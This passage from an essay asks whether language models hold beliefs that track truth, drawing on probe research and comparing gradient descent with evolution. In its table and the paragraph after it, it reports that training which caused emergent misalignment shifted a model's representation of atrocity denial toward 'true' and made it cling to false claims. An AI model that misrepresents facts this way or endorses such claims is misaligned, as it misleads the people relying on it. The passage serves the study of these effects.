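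These results are good evidence that capable models have something that works like a degree of belief, at least for yes-or-no questions of this kind, but not that the beliefs are true, because concordance measures only how well a model's responses agree with one another. Suppose a model always gave the opposite of the right probability, such as a 0.9 chance of kidney disease for a patient whose real chance was 0.1. It would recommend tests for healthy patients and bet that they were ill, and its responses would be as consistent as those of an accurate model.

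Levinstein and Herrmann make the same point about any test that checks only for coherence. The probability that a claim is true and the probability that it is false add up to 1, but so do the probability that it is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it is not both. A number that obeys the laws of probability might therefore measure whether a claim is true, or whether it is both true and commonly believed. To find out which, we have to compare the number with the facts, preferably facts that most people get wrong.

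### Looking inside

Researchers can also look for a representation of truth inside a model, which Plantinga's critics can't do with early humans. They record the network's internal states while it processes statements they know to be true or false, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. The early results were poor. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann trained one kind of probe that judged scientific statements with about 82 percent accuracy, but its accuracy fell to about 40 percent, worse than guessing, when they added "not" to the statements. Another kind, which relied on coherence, mostly learned to detect whether a sentence contained a negation.

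Later work suggests that part of the problem was assuming that every statement registers as either true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) studied 16 openly available models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Besides true and false statements, they used statements about things they had invented, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Common probes often confidently classified these as true or false, and transferred poorly to other subjects. They then built a probe with three categories and found separate signals for true, false and neither. Shifting a model's internal states along the probe's truth direction also changed how likely the model was to produce the correct word, which suggests that the model uses this information.

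This is better evidence than coherence, because the researchers checked the labels against geographical, medical and dictionary databases. But the statements were simple, and nearly every text that mentions such facts is right about them, so a signal for truth would be very hard to distinguish from a signal for agreement with reliable texts.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical characters and examined false claims that the character would have accepted. For Darwin, one such claim was that light waves travel through an invisible medium called the luminiferous aether. They scaled their probe readings so that 0 was the average for false statements and 1 was the average for true ones. They also had the model assert a false claim, then challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

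The table shows their results for the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 after three kinds of further training. The first used 300 answers written in character. The second, Open Character Training, was more thorough and based on a written description of the character. The third produced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many other ways. For that model, the false claims were mostly about harmful subjects rather than a character's beliefs.

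| Further training | Shift of false claims toward the true end of the scale | How often the model kept to a false claim when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Training that caused emergent misalignment | 0.28 (for claims about historical atrocities) | 56% |

After the first kind of training, the model talked like the character but usually withdrew the character's false claims when challenged, and the probe's readings hardly changed. Training can therefore change what a system says while barely changing how it represents the facts. Plantinga points to the same gap between behavior and belief, but here the representation is more accurate than the behavior.

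The third kind of training is more worrying because it moved statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities toward the true end of the scale, even though nobody had trained the model to deny them. Training that targets behavior in one area can apparently make a model's representation of the facts less accurate in another. Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may detect how plausible or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. The probe's reading for a statement helped predict whether the model would defend it, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.21.

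### Where evolution and gradient training differ

Developers adjust a network's parameters by gradient descent. A computer works out how a slight change in each parameter would affect the network's score, then changes all the parameters at once to improve the score. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superhuman AI, compares this with natural selection. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, or roughly 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and natural selection can add only a little information to it in each generation. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of parameters after every batch of text.

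The supplement uses the comparison to argue that AI systems won't acquire human values, but it also bears on belief. Our genes have no room for a separate belief about every tiger and tree, so selection had to build faculties that could learn about them. Nor do our genes have room for a separate desire to offset each error, as the odd pairings of belief and desire would require. A large network has room for many separate patterns. It could store the popular view of goldfish for one kind of text and the biologists' view for another, without its training forcing it to choose. If Anyone Builds It points out that a system doesn't have to get drunk to predict what drunk people will say. It can also predict what a writer will write without sharing his beliefs.

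The naturalist's argument that creatures need accurate beliefs because they use them for many purposes is therefore weaker for a text predictor than for an animal. It is stronger if capable models use one estimate for many decisions, as Smolin and Wilder found. The comparison also leaves out learning within a lifetime. A person gets most of her beliefs from experience and from other people, and gradient descent shapes a model in some of the ways that both evolution and this learning shape us.

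Mistakes also have different consequences for animals and models. Suppose that everyone who writes about a certain poisonous berry says it is safe. An animal that treats the berry as safe may die. A model that predicts the word "safe" gets a better score than one that predicts "poisonous", and human raters who have read the same books will also score it higher. The mistake would lower its score only if its training included tasks whose results depended on the berry itself. Some training already works this way. When developers reward a model according to whether the programs it writes run correctly, a popular but false belief about the programming language will lower its score.
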